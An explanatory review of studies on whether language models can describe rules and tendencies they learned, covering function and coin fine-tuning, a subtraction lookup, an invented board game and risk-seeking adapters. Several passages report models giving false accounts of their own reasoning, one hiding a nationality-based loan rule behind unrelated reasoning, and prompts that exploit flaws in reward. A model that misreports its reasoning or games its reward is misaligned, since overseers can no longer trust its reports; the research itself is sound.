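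However, GPT-4 wrote its rule first and could read it while labelling, which explains the close agreement between its statements and labels more simply than self-knowledge does. The 96% agreement shows that GPT-4 could follow a rule it had just written, but not that it would have used the same rule if nobody had asked for one. Loo and colleagues prefer the explanation that a single internal representation produced both the rule and the labels, but their experiment can't establish this because GPT-4 wrote the rule before it labelled.

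There is some evidence that asking GPT-4 for a rule changed how it labelled objects. Its accuracy on the last quarter of objects fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the rules with quantifiers. If GPT-4 had already been using the rules it stated, writing them down should have barely changed its accuracy. But the drops are small and each rule had only one run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

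Repeating the experiment on the same model can no longer settle the matter. Loo and colleagues collected their data in April 2024. When they retested the same version of GPT-4 in March 2025, they couldn't reproduce its earlier performance, probably because OpenAI had changed the model.

### Asking for the rule afterwards

An experimenter can stop a model from following its own written rule by asking for the rule only after the test. Ma and Xu (2025) did this in *Implicit In-Context Learning* with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model that OpenAI had trained for explicit reasoning. They adapted three classic experiments on implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns from an artificial language without being told to look for them, and often can't state what they have learned. Piantadosi and colleagues similarly noticed that people's descriptions of the rules for their shapes were usually much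 less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

In the first experiment, the models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. The regular plural ended in "-ka", but some had irregular endings such as "-po" or "-lee". The models then gave plurals for six new nouns and explained how they had chosen them. With five regular nouns and four exceptions, o3-mini used "-ka" for 76% of the new plurals and named it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. With only three regular nouns, the figures were 57% and 7 of 15. In that harder version, runs that used "-ka" more were also more likely to name it (correlation 0.66).

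GPT-4o used "-ka" for 42% of the new plurals in the easier version and 5% in the harder one. It never correctly identified the regular ending, although in a few runs it recognised that there was one. In some of those runs, it named both "-ka" and "-po" as regular. GPT-4o may have been applying a pattern in the easier version that it couldn't state, but it applied the pattern so unevenly that it may not have had a clear rule to state.

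The second experiment used two-part sentences in which certain short words had to come before certain longer ones. In this task, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, including the grammatical ones. In many runs it explained that it had accepted only sentences matching the examples, which was an accurate description of its judgments but a poor rule for the language. GPT-4o told the two kinds of word apart and could repair sentences with the wrong order, but it couldn't say which short words went with which longer ones. In the third experiment, which used strings of letters and two grammars, both models, like people, answered questions about the simpler grammar more accurately.

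Asking o3-mini to explain itself afterwards also has a weakness, because its earlier answers were still in the conversation and it may simply have summarised them.

### Changing the label to see if the rule changes

The most direct way to find out whether a stated rule produced a label is to intervene on the model. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study from Brown University, did this with the coloured shapes. The experimenters asked a small Llama 3.1 model to label an object and then state the rule.

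In one test, researchers took a run in which the model labelled an object correctly and another in which they had altered the example labels until the model gave the wrong answer. They copied activations from one run into the other, a few layers and words at a time, and recorded whether the label or the stated rule changed. If the label and the stated rule both came from a single internal rule, changing that rule should sometimes change both. For the two rules they tested, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", the stated rule never changed when the label did.

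The experimenters conclude that the model probably used one representation for labelling and another for stating the rule. For "not a circle", however, the changes that affected the label were mostly in early layers, at the words describing the object. These changes may have altered how the model processed the object rather than which rule it applied. If so, even a model that reports its rule faithfully should still state the same rule. The experiment also tested only two rules, with one run for each, so the result is suggestive at best.

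A simpler test gave stronger evidence. After the model had labelled an object, the experimenters replaced the label with its opposite and then asked for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time, averaged over the rules they tried. The swap came after the model had chosen its original label, so it can't have affected that choice. The model must therefore have based its stated rule at least partly on the text in its context, including the swapped label, which it had never given.

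If the model treated the swapped label as one more example, revising the rule was a sensible response, and a person working from the same lists might do the same. The revision therefore doesn't show that the model was making up excuses. But a model reporting the rule it had actually used would have had no reason to change its answer.

The experimenters also gave the model the same examples with two different objects to label, chosen so that both should get the same label under the real rule. The model's stated rule changed meaningfully between the two in about 80% of cases. A new unlabelled object gives no information about the rule, so a model with a settled rule should have stated the same one both times.

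Model size may explain much of this. An earlier comparison in the same study found that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B did better than GPT-4 at labelling the shapes and stating rules that fitted, although ChatGPT graded their answers and may have made mistakes. Small models did well when they only had to label, but poorly when they also had to state the rule. The experimenters suspect that the small Llama model couldn't use the same rule in both steps. The same interventions might give a different result on the larger models.

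## Functions and coin biases learned from single data points

The fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to state its word rules even with examples of each rule in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots*, published in June 2024, reported the first clear success without any examples in the prompt, so the model had to rely on what it had learned during fine-tuning. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the exact scores now matter less than how it ruled out lucky guesses.

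### Nineteen functions with random names

The experimenters wrote 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14, x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by 2) and ⌊x/3⌋ (divide by 3 and round down). They gave each one a name of six random letters, such as "rkadzu". A typical training example is a few lines of Python code that import a function and print its value for one input. If rkadzu is ⌊x/3⌋ and the input is 19, the output is 6. But x − 13 also turns 19 into 6, so the model has to combine many pairs from separate training examples to identify the function.

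The experimenters trained GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples with inputs from −99 to 98. About half were single input-output pairs, enough to cover every input of every function around 13 times. The rest combined functions from a group of eight, for instance by adding two outputs. The model saw the other 11 functions only in single pairs. No training example contained a definition or asked for one. The experimenters ran the whole procedure ten times with new names and data.

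They then asked the model, in a fresh prompt, to write a line of Python that computes the same thing as a function. To grade the answer, they ran the code on a range of inputs and compared its outputs with the real function's. In other questions, they had the model choose from five descriptions in plain English, or gave it an output and asked for an input that would produce it. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

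| Question | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the definition | 43 | 3 |
| Choose the right description out of five | 74 | 20 |
| Find an input for a given output | 60 | 11 |

The wrong-name test is the baseline for the first two questions, so a model that reliably scores above it has connected definitions with names. The experimenters trained all 19 functions together because training a single function would leave no wrong names to ask about.

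The 3% baseline for written definitions is below the 5% expected from random picks because some answers weren't among the 19 definitions. This makes the baseline slightly too easy to beat, but the difference hardly matters because the model scored 43%.

### Definitions that came out wrong

Accuracy averaged 43% but varied widely between functions. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The experimenters suggest that it recognized that the function added a small number but struggled to say which. They don't know why x − 1 was so much easier, and they warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

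The model also performed poorly on functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Unfamiliar numbers were less of a problem. In a second set of functions, with constants of up to 1,000, models could define even x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in their earlier training.

Some wrong answers came from a misunderstanding of the question. For example, when the random name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the text Python displays to identify a function in memory, instead of a definition.

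GPT-3.5 was better at finding an input that gives a certain output (60%) than at defining the function (43%), although it was trained only to go from input to output. So it could probably use some functions that it couldn't define. The gap may overstate how many, because some outputs have many correct inputs. For example, if x mod 2 is 1, any odd number is a correct answer.

### A coin's bias from single flips

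A few well-chosen input-output pairs can be enough to identify a function, because it always gives the same output for the same input, but a coin's bias only shows over many flips. The experimenters made up four coins with names like "KLS". Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails to the same degree. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half. Each training example depended on one flip and sometimes reported it indirectly, for instance by printing "success" if the flip matched a bet.

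It takes a lot of flips to tell 70% from 80%. The expected shares of heads differ by 0.1, and the share in n flips varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n) for one coin and √(0.8 × 0.2/n) for the other. To be right 90% of the time, an observer needs the gap to be about 1.28 times the sum of the two, which gives:

n ≈ (1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

The experimenters' exact calculation gives 122 flips, or 200 to be right 95% of the time.

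When asked whether a biased coin was more likely to have landed on a given side 70 or 80 times out of 100, every model preferred 80, which was wrong for half of them. But the models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly than the others did, and the strength of the preference sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models into the right group. The models had learned the difference between the coins, but an experimenter could not have detected this from a single model's answer.

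GPT-3.5 could usually identify which side a coin favoured, but it couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well at both, though it was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating the exact bias.

A general bias toward certain answers also affected the hidden-city task. When the correct answer was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The experimenters therefore used only famous cities, and GPT-3.5 named the correct one 56% of the time.

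### Two functions and no name

In all of these tasks, the model could attach what it learned to a name. The name was also a clue that there was something to learn, since a function called rkadzu presumably does one definite thing. *Connecting the Dots* removed both aids in a task called Mixture of Functions.

The experimenters trained each model on two functions from a set of five: x + 5, 3x, x − 1, x mod 2 and ⌊x/2⌋. Each training document used one of the two and contained an instruction such as "Map the input to the output", followed by three inputs and their outputs. For example, one document might turn 76, 45 and −19 into 75, 44 and −20, using x − 1, and the next might start by turning −26 into −78, using 3x. The documents didn't include the functions' names or any statement that there were two. The model has to split its first prediction between two possible outputs, but can work out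 which function is in use after seeing the first answer. GPT-3.5 learned to do this almost perfectly.

To test whether GPT-3.5 could say what it had learned, the experimenters showed it a similar prompt with the outputs blanked out and asked which of the five functions they could have chosen. An answer was correct only if it named both of the right functions and no others. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than a baseline measuring how often models pick a given pair regardless of their training. It was also better at saying how many functions there were than the untrained model, which was right about 20% of the time.

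This test is harder than naming a coin's bias or defining rkadzu because the model can't look up a value stored under a name. It has to recognise that its own predictions follow two patterns and then identify both. The scoring is also stricter, so part of the drop from 74% in the earlier multiple-choice test comes from the scoring rather than the missing names. The experimenters acknowledge that the model may have tied what it learned to the format of the training documents, which the blanked-out prompt still resembles.

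The experimenters trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out the 19 functions because of the cost, and GPT-4 scored higher on average in all four. On the coins and the mixture, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its higher scores there can't be due to learning the data better. But larger models don't always do better. When models had to learn hidden values of 0 or 1 from whether sums of those values were odd or even, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was better at stating the values than the 70-billion-weight version.

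### Putting the same documents in the prompt

The experimenters also gave a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions without letting it reason in writing. On average, it did worse than the fine-tuned models in every task. With cities, coins and the odd-or-even sums, it did no better than its baseline. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

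The researchers advise against reading much into the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting. They chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and did not try to optimize the prompts. The comparison was also uneven, since the fine-tuned model had seen about 5,000 relevant examples for each question about a function. GPT-4 did better from the prompt in early trials. A current model that can reason at length would probably find ⌊x/3⌋ from a handful of pairs, so the result describes GPT-3.5 answering without such reasoning.

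A fine-tuned model might have memorised individual pairs and worked out the definition only when asked. The experimenters think this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 struggled to find the answer even with the examples in its prompt, and having to recall them first should make the task harder still. This argument is reasonable for cities and coins but weaker for functions, where the model did beat its baseline from the prompt without fine-tuning.

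### A fact about the function or about the model

The question "What does rkadzu compute?" is about the function rkadzu, and the model can answer it as it would a question about the capital of France, by recalling something it has learned about a named thing. The answer, "divide by 3 and round down", can look like a description of the model because the model also computes rkadzu itself whenever it predicts one of its outputs.

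That description may be false. The model saw each of the 198 inputs about 13 times, so it could have memorised a table of outputs, or used different shortcuts for different inputs. "Divide by 3 and round down" would still be the correct definition of rkadzu and fit the model's outputs, but it wouldn't describe how the model produced them. *Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can learn a fact from scattered examples and then state it. Whether a model can describe itself is a separate question, and none of the questions about functions asked the model how it arrived at its outputs.

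After fine-tuning, the models exaggerated the coins' biases, giving the favoured side roughly 82% of the time for a 70% coin and 97% for an 80% coin. So when a model said "80" about a 70% coin, it was wrong about the coin but nearly right about its own predictions. Scoring the models' free-form answers against these learned biases instead of the true ones raised GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's, so it is unclear whether the models were reporting the coins' true biases or their own learned ones.

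Mixture of Functions comes closest to self-description, because there is no named object for the model to describe. But the model was asked which functions the experimenter could have chosen, and it could answer that as a question about the task rather than about itself.

### Later tests on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the function and city tasks in 2025 on the open-weights model Gemma 3 12B and found that success depended heavily on which layers they trained. With LoRA adapters in every layer, the model could answer almost no questions about the functions or cities. An adapter in a single early layer worked well for 3x + 2, one of the functions that had given GPT-3.5 trouble. For Tokyo, only adapters in a few middle layers had any real success. Wang and colleagues suspect that training every layer made the model fit the training examples too closely. If so, a model may fail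 to state what it has learned because of the training method, and a different adapter trained on the same data might succeed.

For functions and cities, it was enough to add a trained steering vector only at the made-up name in the prompt. This fits the idea that the model learns a fact about the name, which it then describes. It isn't proof, because the experimenters chose where to add the vector, and ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

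Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, restrict training to the names even more tightly. They add new words to a model and train only the numbers that represent those words, using facts such as a < b and b < c. They then test relations absent from the training data, such as a < c, and find that performance varies with task complexity. Because only those numbers change, whatever the model learns is about the new words and not about its own behaviour.

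A model can also learn a fact about a named character and then have to work out that it is that character. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The experimenters then filled the prompt with replies in one chatbot's style, presented as the model's own, and asked the model to state its name and describe its behaviour.

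GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin after seeing German replies, but both models mostly failed to name the other two chatbots. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels than before seeing them. The models were more accurate at describing the behaviour than at giving the name. They could describe it by summarising the replies in the prompt, whereas naming the chatbot required them to connect what they seemed to be doing with a fact from training.

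## Games and lookups learned without words

Most of the rules in the experiments described so far fit into a short phrase, such as "contains 'lizard'" or "divide by 3 and round down". A procedure with several steps is harder to describe, especially if the model never writes the steps down. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Emil Ryd tested whether models could describe such procedures after learning them from examples.

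Ryd used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The second is a reasoning model, which normally works through a problem in writing before it answers. For the main experiments, Ryd fine-tuned both to answer in a single forward pass, without written reasoning. The intermediate steps then exist only in the model's activations, so the model has no written record of them to draw on when asked how it got the answer.

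### A subtraction that nobody mentions

One of the four tasks was a lookup with two tables. The first matched Greek letters to numbers, and the second matched numbers to colours. The model received both tables and two letters, and had to name a colour.

Suppose the first table assigns 7 to α and 3 to δ, and the second assigns green to 4 and red to 10. The right answer for α and δ is green, because 7 − 3 = 4. A model that added the numbers would answer red. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn from the training examples to subtract the smaller number from the larger.

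Both tables are random and change with every example, so the model can't memorise that α and δ make green. Ryd also tested the models on unfamiliar tables. A model that does well must somehow get from 7 and 3 to 4, and a faithful articulation has to mention the difference between the two numbers. "I looked up the two letters and found the colour" would be true but would leave out the one step the model had to work out for itself.

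This makes the lookup a better test than a function like rkadzu, for which a model could have memorised a table of outputs. If a model picks the right colours but doesn't mention subtraction, it is unlikely to be describing some other method that works equally well.

### Sorting, chess and an invented game

The easiest task was to put four to eight whole numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order. Ryd included it as a baseline, because a model that couldn't state this rule would be unlikely to state a harder one. The hardest task was to give the first move of a chess puzzle's solution.

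The fourth task, Hot Square Capture, is a two-player game made up for the study, so the models had no earlier knowledge of it. Each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square up, down, left or right. White starts on a1 and Black on d4. Columns a to d count as 1 to 4, and a square is "hot" if its column and row add up to an even number. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only when moving from a hot square. For example, White can capture a piece on b3 from b2 (2 + 2 = 4), but can't capture a piece on b2 from b3 (2 + 3 = 5). Squares that share a side are never both hot, so when the pieces are on two such squares, only one can capture the other.

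The game has 480 positions, counting whose turn it is, and Ryd calculated the best moves for all of them. With best play, 86% are draws. The player to move can capture immediately in 48 positions. In another 48, the pieces are side by side, but the player to move is on the wrong kind of square to capture.

### Better play, invented rules

Ryd measured how well the models did each task and asked them for two kinds of explanation. After a move, the model had to justify it and say how it changed the board. For every task except chess, the model also had to explain the rules in a separate conversation that contained no moves. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the explanations against the real rules.

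Both models got better at all four tasks during training, but their explanations of chess moves and of Hot Square Capture did not improve. Ryd concludes that overall the models couldn't give a correct reason for their answers, with a partial exception for sorting.

The models usually gave a reason anyway, and it was usually false. One model explained that a legal move in Hot Square Capture had to end on an "empty piece", with a hot square between the two players. This report was hallucinated, since the game has no such rule and following it could hardly have produced good moves. The mention of hot squares doesn't show that the model had learned what they do, because the words are in the game's name.

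Hot Square Capture is weaker evidence than the lookup, because a model could memorise a good move for each of 480 positions and so have no rule to report. Inventing a rule would still be an error, but failing to state the real one wouldn't show that the model lacked access to its own reasoning.

Both models did better on sorting, where they could justify their sorted lists and state the rule, though not reliably. The justifications are easy to explain because the sorted list was still in the conversation and was visibly in increasing order.

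As an example of an unreliable answer, Ryd cites a model that said it sorted numbers by the length of their text and then alphabetically. But for whole numbers from 1 to 100, that rule gives the same order as sorting by value (7, 12, 85, 100), so the answer is accurate for every list the model trained on. To distinguish the two rules, an experimenter would need to try negative numbers, because sorting by length would put 7 before −3.

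### The lookup that models explained before training

Ryd also trained a model on a version of the lookup that added the two numbers instead of subtracting them. Given 7 and 3, the model had to look up the colour for 10. This time, the model stated the right rule in a substantial share of its answers.

When Ryd asked the model the same question before training, it named addition about as often. A person who saw two tables and two letters might also guess that the numbers should be added, so the right answer was no evidence that the model had learned anything about itself.

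This untrained model answered, whereas those in *Connecting the Dots* often refused, and its guesses were enough to account for the result. Ryd suspects that guessing also explains the correct statements of the sorting rule, since increasing order is the most obvious way to sort numbers.

### Letting the models think in writing

The models might have failed to explain themselves because Ryd had trained them to answer without explaining. To test this, Ryd trained both models on Hot Square Capture with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The models could write any reasoning before each move.

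Llama and gpt-oss-20b both learned to play the game, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and neither could state the rules or justify its moves afterwards. Before training, both had said they didn't know the game. After training, Llama gave false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know the rules, which is less misleading.

Ryd had expected the models to develop coherent reasoning. Caleb Biddulph had questioned this in an earlier post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a successful answer, whether or not the writing helped. If the model can find the answer in a single pass, it earns no extra reward by writing the rule down. Ryd's main experiments had already shown that both models could learn Hot Square Capture without written reasoning.

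Biddulph's main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for approving loans to every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. The model followed this rule for about 99.5% of new applicants, but never gave nationality as a reason. When Arditi made it answer without reasoning first, it still followed the rule 74% or 81% of the time, depending on the prompt.

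The model's reasoning did affect its decisions, however. In cases where the reasoning didn't mention nationality, the experimenters kept the reasoning the same and swapped the applicant's nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations did not change. The model had apparently written its reasoning to favour one decision, so the reasoning could carry the effect of the rule without stating it. A similar test on Hot Square Capture would show whether the models' unreadable reasoning contributed to their moves.

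### Small models and narrow training

Both of Ryd's models are small by current standards, and a larger one might do better, but size alone can't explain the failure. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a model with only 9 billion weights on risky choices, and all its answers about its attitude to risk then counted as self-aware. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour, also found that larger models had no significant advantage over smaller ones.

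The comparison with risk is limited because choosing between the words "risk" and "safety" is much easier than describing a lookup, and small models may be able to do only the first. One way to check would be to put a few dozen solved lookups in the prompt of a Llama model without fine-tuning and ask for the rule. If it couldn't find the subtraction even then, the fine-tuned model's failure to mention subtraction would mainly show that Llama is bad at explaining patterns, as GPT-3 was.

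Narrow training is another possible cause. Ryd deliberately trained each model on one form of each task, varying little more than the wording of the request. The models often did noticeably worse when the task changed slightly. For example, a model that could sort a list had trouble inserting a new number into a sorted list. It may have learned a procedure that works only in the training format, and a question about the rules is very different from that format.

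*Connecting the Dots* used more varied training, and its fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could define many of the functions it was trained on. That model was different and probably larger, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would train Llama on the same subtraction in several forms, such as finding the colour, finding a pair of letters that gives a certain colour, and choosing which of two pairs has the larger difference.

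### Models that lose the words

Training can also damage a model's ability to explain anything. Ryd partly prevented this by mixing ordinary instructions into the training data. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer questions about chess with a move. Without the ordinary instructions, they completely lost the ability to justify moves. Llama's explanations referred to pieces by their squares, such as "the a1", instead of as knights or queens. Ryd accepts that the chess results can't distinguish a model that has no access to its reasoning from one that can no longer talk about chess.

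In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) used a control that can detect this kind of damage. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with other ingredients. When asked what it would put in a new dish, the model avoided all five about 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. But when asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five.

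The control question was what a professional chef would use in the traditional dish. The model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes before training and 36% afterwards. Training had made it less likely to write words like "garlic" even when describing someone else's cooking. Such a model will have trouble listing garlic among the things it avoids, whatever information it has about itself. Adding 20 training examples that named all five ingredients didn't raise the score.

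Agarwal treats the result as a loss of reporting ability because the untrained model named 0.48 ingredients on average. But the untrained model used these ingredients freely and had no ban to report, so 0.48 is a baseline for guessing, and most of the model's answers must have misdescribed its own cooking.

Agarwal also argues that the trained model kept some access to its constraint. When the model was asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that knew only how often each ingredient was missing. The 87.8% figure is hard to accept as it stands, because garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes behind it, which is inconsistent with a model that avoids all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. Listing ingredients is also close to the trained behaviour, so a match would show consistent behaviour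 more than an ability to describe it.

General damage is a less convincing explanation for the lookup and Hot Square Capture, where training was shorter than for chess. After training, Llama could still write fluent rules for Hot Square Capture, but they were wrong.

### A trait or a bare pattern

In a comment on Ryd's study, Biddulph proposed an explanation that would also account for the successes with risk-seeking models. Developers train a language model to answer as a particular character, the helpful assistant. When fine-tuning teaches the model a new behaviour, the model might learn it as a trait of this character or as a habit of producing certain text that has nothing to do with the character. Under Biddulph's explanation, the assistant can describe its traits when asked about itself, but not these habits.

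Whether a model learns something about the assistant or only learns what to output would depend on what it already knows about people. Someone who keeps choosing gambles is probably a risk-taker, so a model trained to choose gambles can easily learn that the assistant is one. But no familiar kind of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so a model trained on that task would learn to produce "green" without learning that the assistant knows why. From the assistant's point of view, the right colour would be a coincidence.

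Biddulph calls this a very rough intuition, and nobody has tested it directly. Its main strength is that it explains why the same kind of training can produce an accurate self-description in one experiment and an invented rule in another. But risk-seeking is also easier to describe than the lookup, which has nothing to do with character.

The functions in *Connecting the Dots* are a problem for the proposal, because GPT-3.5 could define many of them even though no familiar kind of person computes x + 14 when somebody mentions a string of random letters. A defender could reply that the model learned a fact about a named function, which the assistant can recall like any other fact. But then Llama should also have been able to learn facts about a game named Hot Square Capture. Narrow training fits the difference between these results better than the distinction between traits and patterns does.

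*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories about human characters and found that the assistant picked up the characters' behaviour. It even picked up arbitrary quirks that are unlikely to belong to any familiar type of character, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. If those quirks became part of the assistant's character, that character can include behaviours that don't make sense as personality traits. The finding is about what the assistant does, though, and a model could acquire a quirk without being able to describe it.

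### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could train one copy of Llama on risky choices and another on the subtracted lookup, with the same amount of training and the same share of ordinary instructions. If the first copy described its behaviour and the second didn't, neither small size nor general damage could fully explain the second copy's failure. The two tasks would still differ in difficulty, so a third copy could learn an arbitrary preference that is as easy to state as a preference for risk, such as always choosing the gamble whose prize is an even number. Biddulph's proposal predicts that this copy would describe its behaviour much less well than the first, so equal performance would be evidence against the proposal.

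The reverse test would keep the subtraction task but have the training prompts present the assistant as the inventor of the table game, who would naturally know how it works. If Biddulph is right, the model should then be more likely to state the rule. The experimenter would also have to give the same prompt to a model that wasn't trained on the game, because a model told that it invented a game may just guess more boldly. Training a model to report its behaviour, as Anthropic researchers have done with an adapter, might also change whether it treats a rule as something the assistant knows.

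Ryd and Biddulph discussed a way to score such descriptions without another model's judgment. The trained model would write general instructions for the task, and an untrained copy would try to follow them. If the copy started choosing the right colours, the instructions must have conveyed the subtraction. The instructions would have to be the same for every example, since otherwise the trained model could just give the copy each answer.

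In a similar experiment, Biddulph and Carroll improved a model's instructions instead of its weights. The resulting prompts described the model's strategies in readable language, including ways of exploiting flaws in how the experimenters awarded reward. As Ryd pointed out, this doesn't test whether a model can describe a strategy learned in its weights. To test that, the model that learned the task has to write the instructions, and they have to work better than instructions written by a model that never learned it.

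## Risk-seeking, insecure code and a hidden target word

A tendency to take risks is much easier to put into words than a lookup with an unmentioned subtraction, and models have described such tendencies far more accurately. The best-known evidence comes from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the idea of behavioural self-awareness. Other teams have since repeated three of its settings on models with public weights, which let them also examine what the training changed inside the model.

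### Gambles, flawed code and a word game

In the risk setting, every training example offers a gamble and a safer option, and the model learns to pick the gamble. Wang and colleagues note that the examples never label either option as risky. The training set is small. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a forum post about repeating the experiment, gives its size as 288 multiple-choice questions. After this training, a model asked to rate its "risk predisposition from 1 to 10" gives a rating that fits the choices it learned to make. The same is true of a model trained to pick the safe options.

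In the code setting, the model learns to write software with security flaws, such as C code that leaks memory. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), such a model can state "The code I write is insecure". Training on insecure code can also make a model harmful in unrelated ways. Whether the model then rates itself as harmful is a separate question.

The third setting is a game called Make Me Say. The model has a secret target word, such as "ring", and talks to a partner who doesn't know about the game. The model wins if the partner says "ring", as long as the model never says the word itself and the partner can't work out what the word was. The model might keep bringing the conversation back to engagements. Afterwards, it has to report its goal, which is much more specific than a preference for risk because there are thousands of possible words.

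### Answers from a very small adapter

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change to the model could produce these self-descriptions. They used a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on one matrix in one layer, and compared it with a larger adapter spread over every layer. They then asked the models several questions about each behaviour.

For risk, the researchers asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and asked it to rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100. They also told it that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked it to describe that behavior in one word. For code, they asked whether the model's code was secure, whether it was vulnerable, and how secure it was from 0 to 100. For the game, they asked the model for a dictionary definition of the word it wanted the user to say, a situation in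 which the word would come up, and a film title containing it. The next table gives the percentage of answers that counted as self-aware.

| Behaviour | Model | Rank 1, one layer | Larger adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85 | 82 |
| Target word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 72 |
| Target word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56 | 68 |

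The rank-1 figures are for the layer that worked best in each setting, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, the tiny adapter did about as well as the large one on risk and code, and only somewhat worse on the game.

These scores are harder to judge because the tables give no rate for the untrained models. For risk and code, guessing is an unlikely explanation. An ordinary assistant asked whether it writes secure or insecure code will presumably say "secure", so it would score well below 50%. For the game, the baseline is difficult to predict. One question said that the user had said "ring" and asked how the model felt, and a model with no target word might well give a cheerful answer. Another asked for a film title, and a model with no target word might still name *The Lord of the Rings* because it is so famous.

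The tables also cover only what the models said about themselves, not how often the risk-trained model chose gambles or how often the code had flaws. A score of 100% therefore means that the descriptions matched the behaviour the experimenters trained for, and the reader has to assume that the models learned it.

### From an adapter to a single vector

Wang and colleagues had found that an adapter for risky choices acts much like a steering vector. Bozoukov and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' method to test whether a single vector could also produce the self-descriptions for code and for the game.

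1. Run a text through the model with the adapter and without it, and record the activations at the adapted layer for each of the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Subtract one set from the other. For token i, the difference is Δhᵢ = h(with adapter)ᵢ − h(without)ᵢ, which is what the adapter added at that point.
3. Find the direction that the 20 differences have in common. Bozoukov and colleagues took the first principal component, the line along which the differences vary most.
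4. Remove the adapter and add this direction, v, to the original model's activations: h(steered) = h(without) + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Ask the steered model the same questions about itself.

The steered models gave self-aware answers 100% of the time for risk-seeking, 76% for insecure code, 64% for the target word "ring" and 53% for the target word "spring". These scores were close to those with the adapter.

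This result is less surprising than it sounds for a rank-1 adapter. The adapter's correction is αBAx, and A has a single row, so Ax is one number. The correction therefore always points along B, and only its strength depends on the text. The adapter is already a steering vector of varying strength, and the experiment shows that the variation hardly matters. Wang and colleagues' original finding was more informative, because their rank-64 adapters could have pushed the activations in many directions but mostly pushed them in one.

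Bozoukov and colleagues also obtained a vector without an adapter, by adjusting it directly until adding it made the completions in the training set as likely as possible. The scores were 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. In the risk setting, the completions were only choices between options, yet the vector fitted to them still changed how the model described itself.

### Why the words change along with the choices

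Wang and colleagues offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain this. The original model already represents risk internally and uses this representation for many purposes, such as following a story about a gambler or giving investment advice. Training has to make the riskier option more likely in a few hundred questions, and pushing the activations towards this representation does so for all of them at once. Because the model also uses the representation when it talks about risk, the same push makes "risk" a more likely answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

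Wang and colleagues extracted vectors for risk and safety at ten layers and counted how many of the ten words the vectors favoured most had to do with risk or safety. The share tended to be lower in the layers where the model was also worse at describing itself, which is one piece of evidence that the descriptions come from a general concept of risk.

The word game fits the hypothesis less well. A vector that made "ring" more likely would make the model lose the game, because it must never say the word. The vector might push towards things connected with rings, such as weddings and jewellery, which would help the model in the conversation and also lead it to the right dictionary definition. Nobody has examined the game vectors to check this.

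### Why the vectors for risk and code are unrelated

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning teaches models a general skill of self-description. If it does, the vectors for different behaviours should share a component. They trained one copy of the Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then measured the cosine similarity between the two copies' vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Over nine comparisons, the similarity ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

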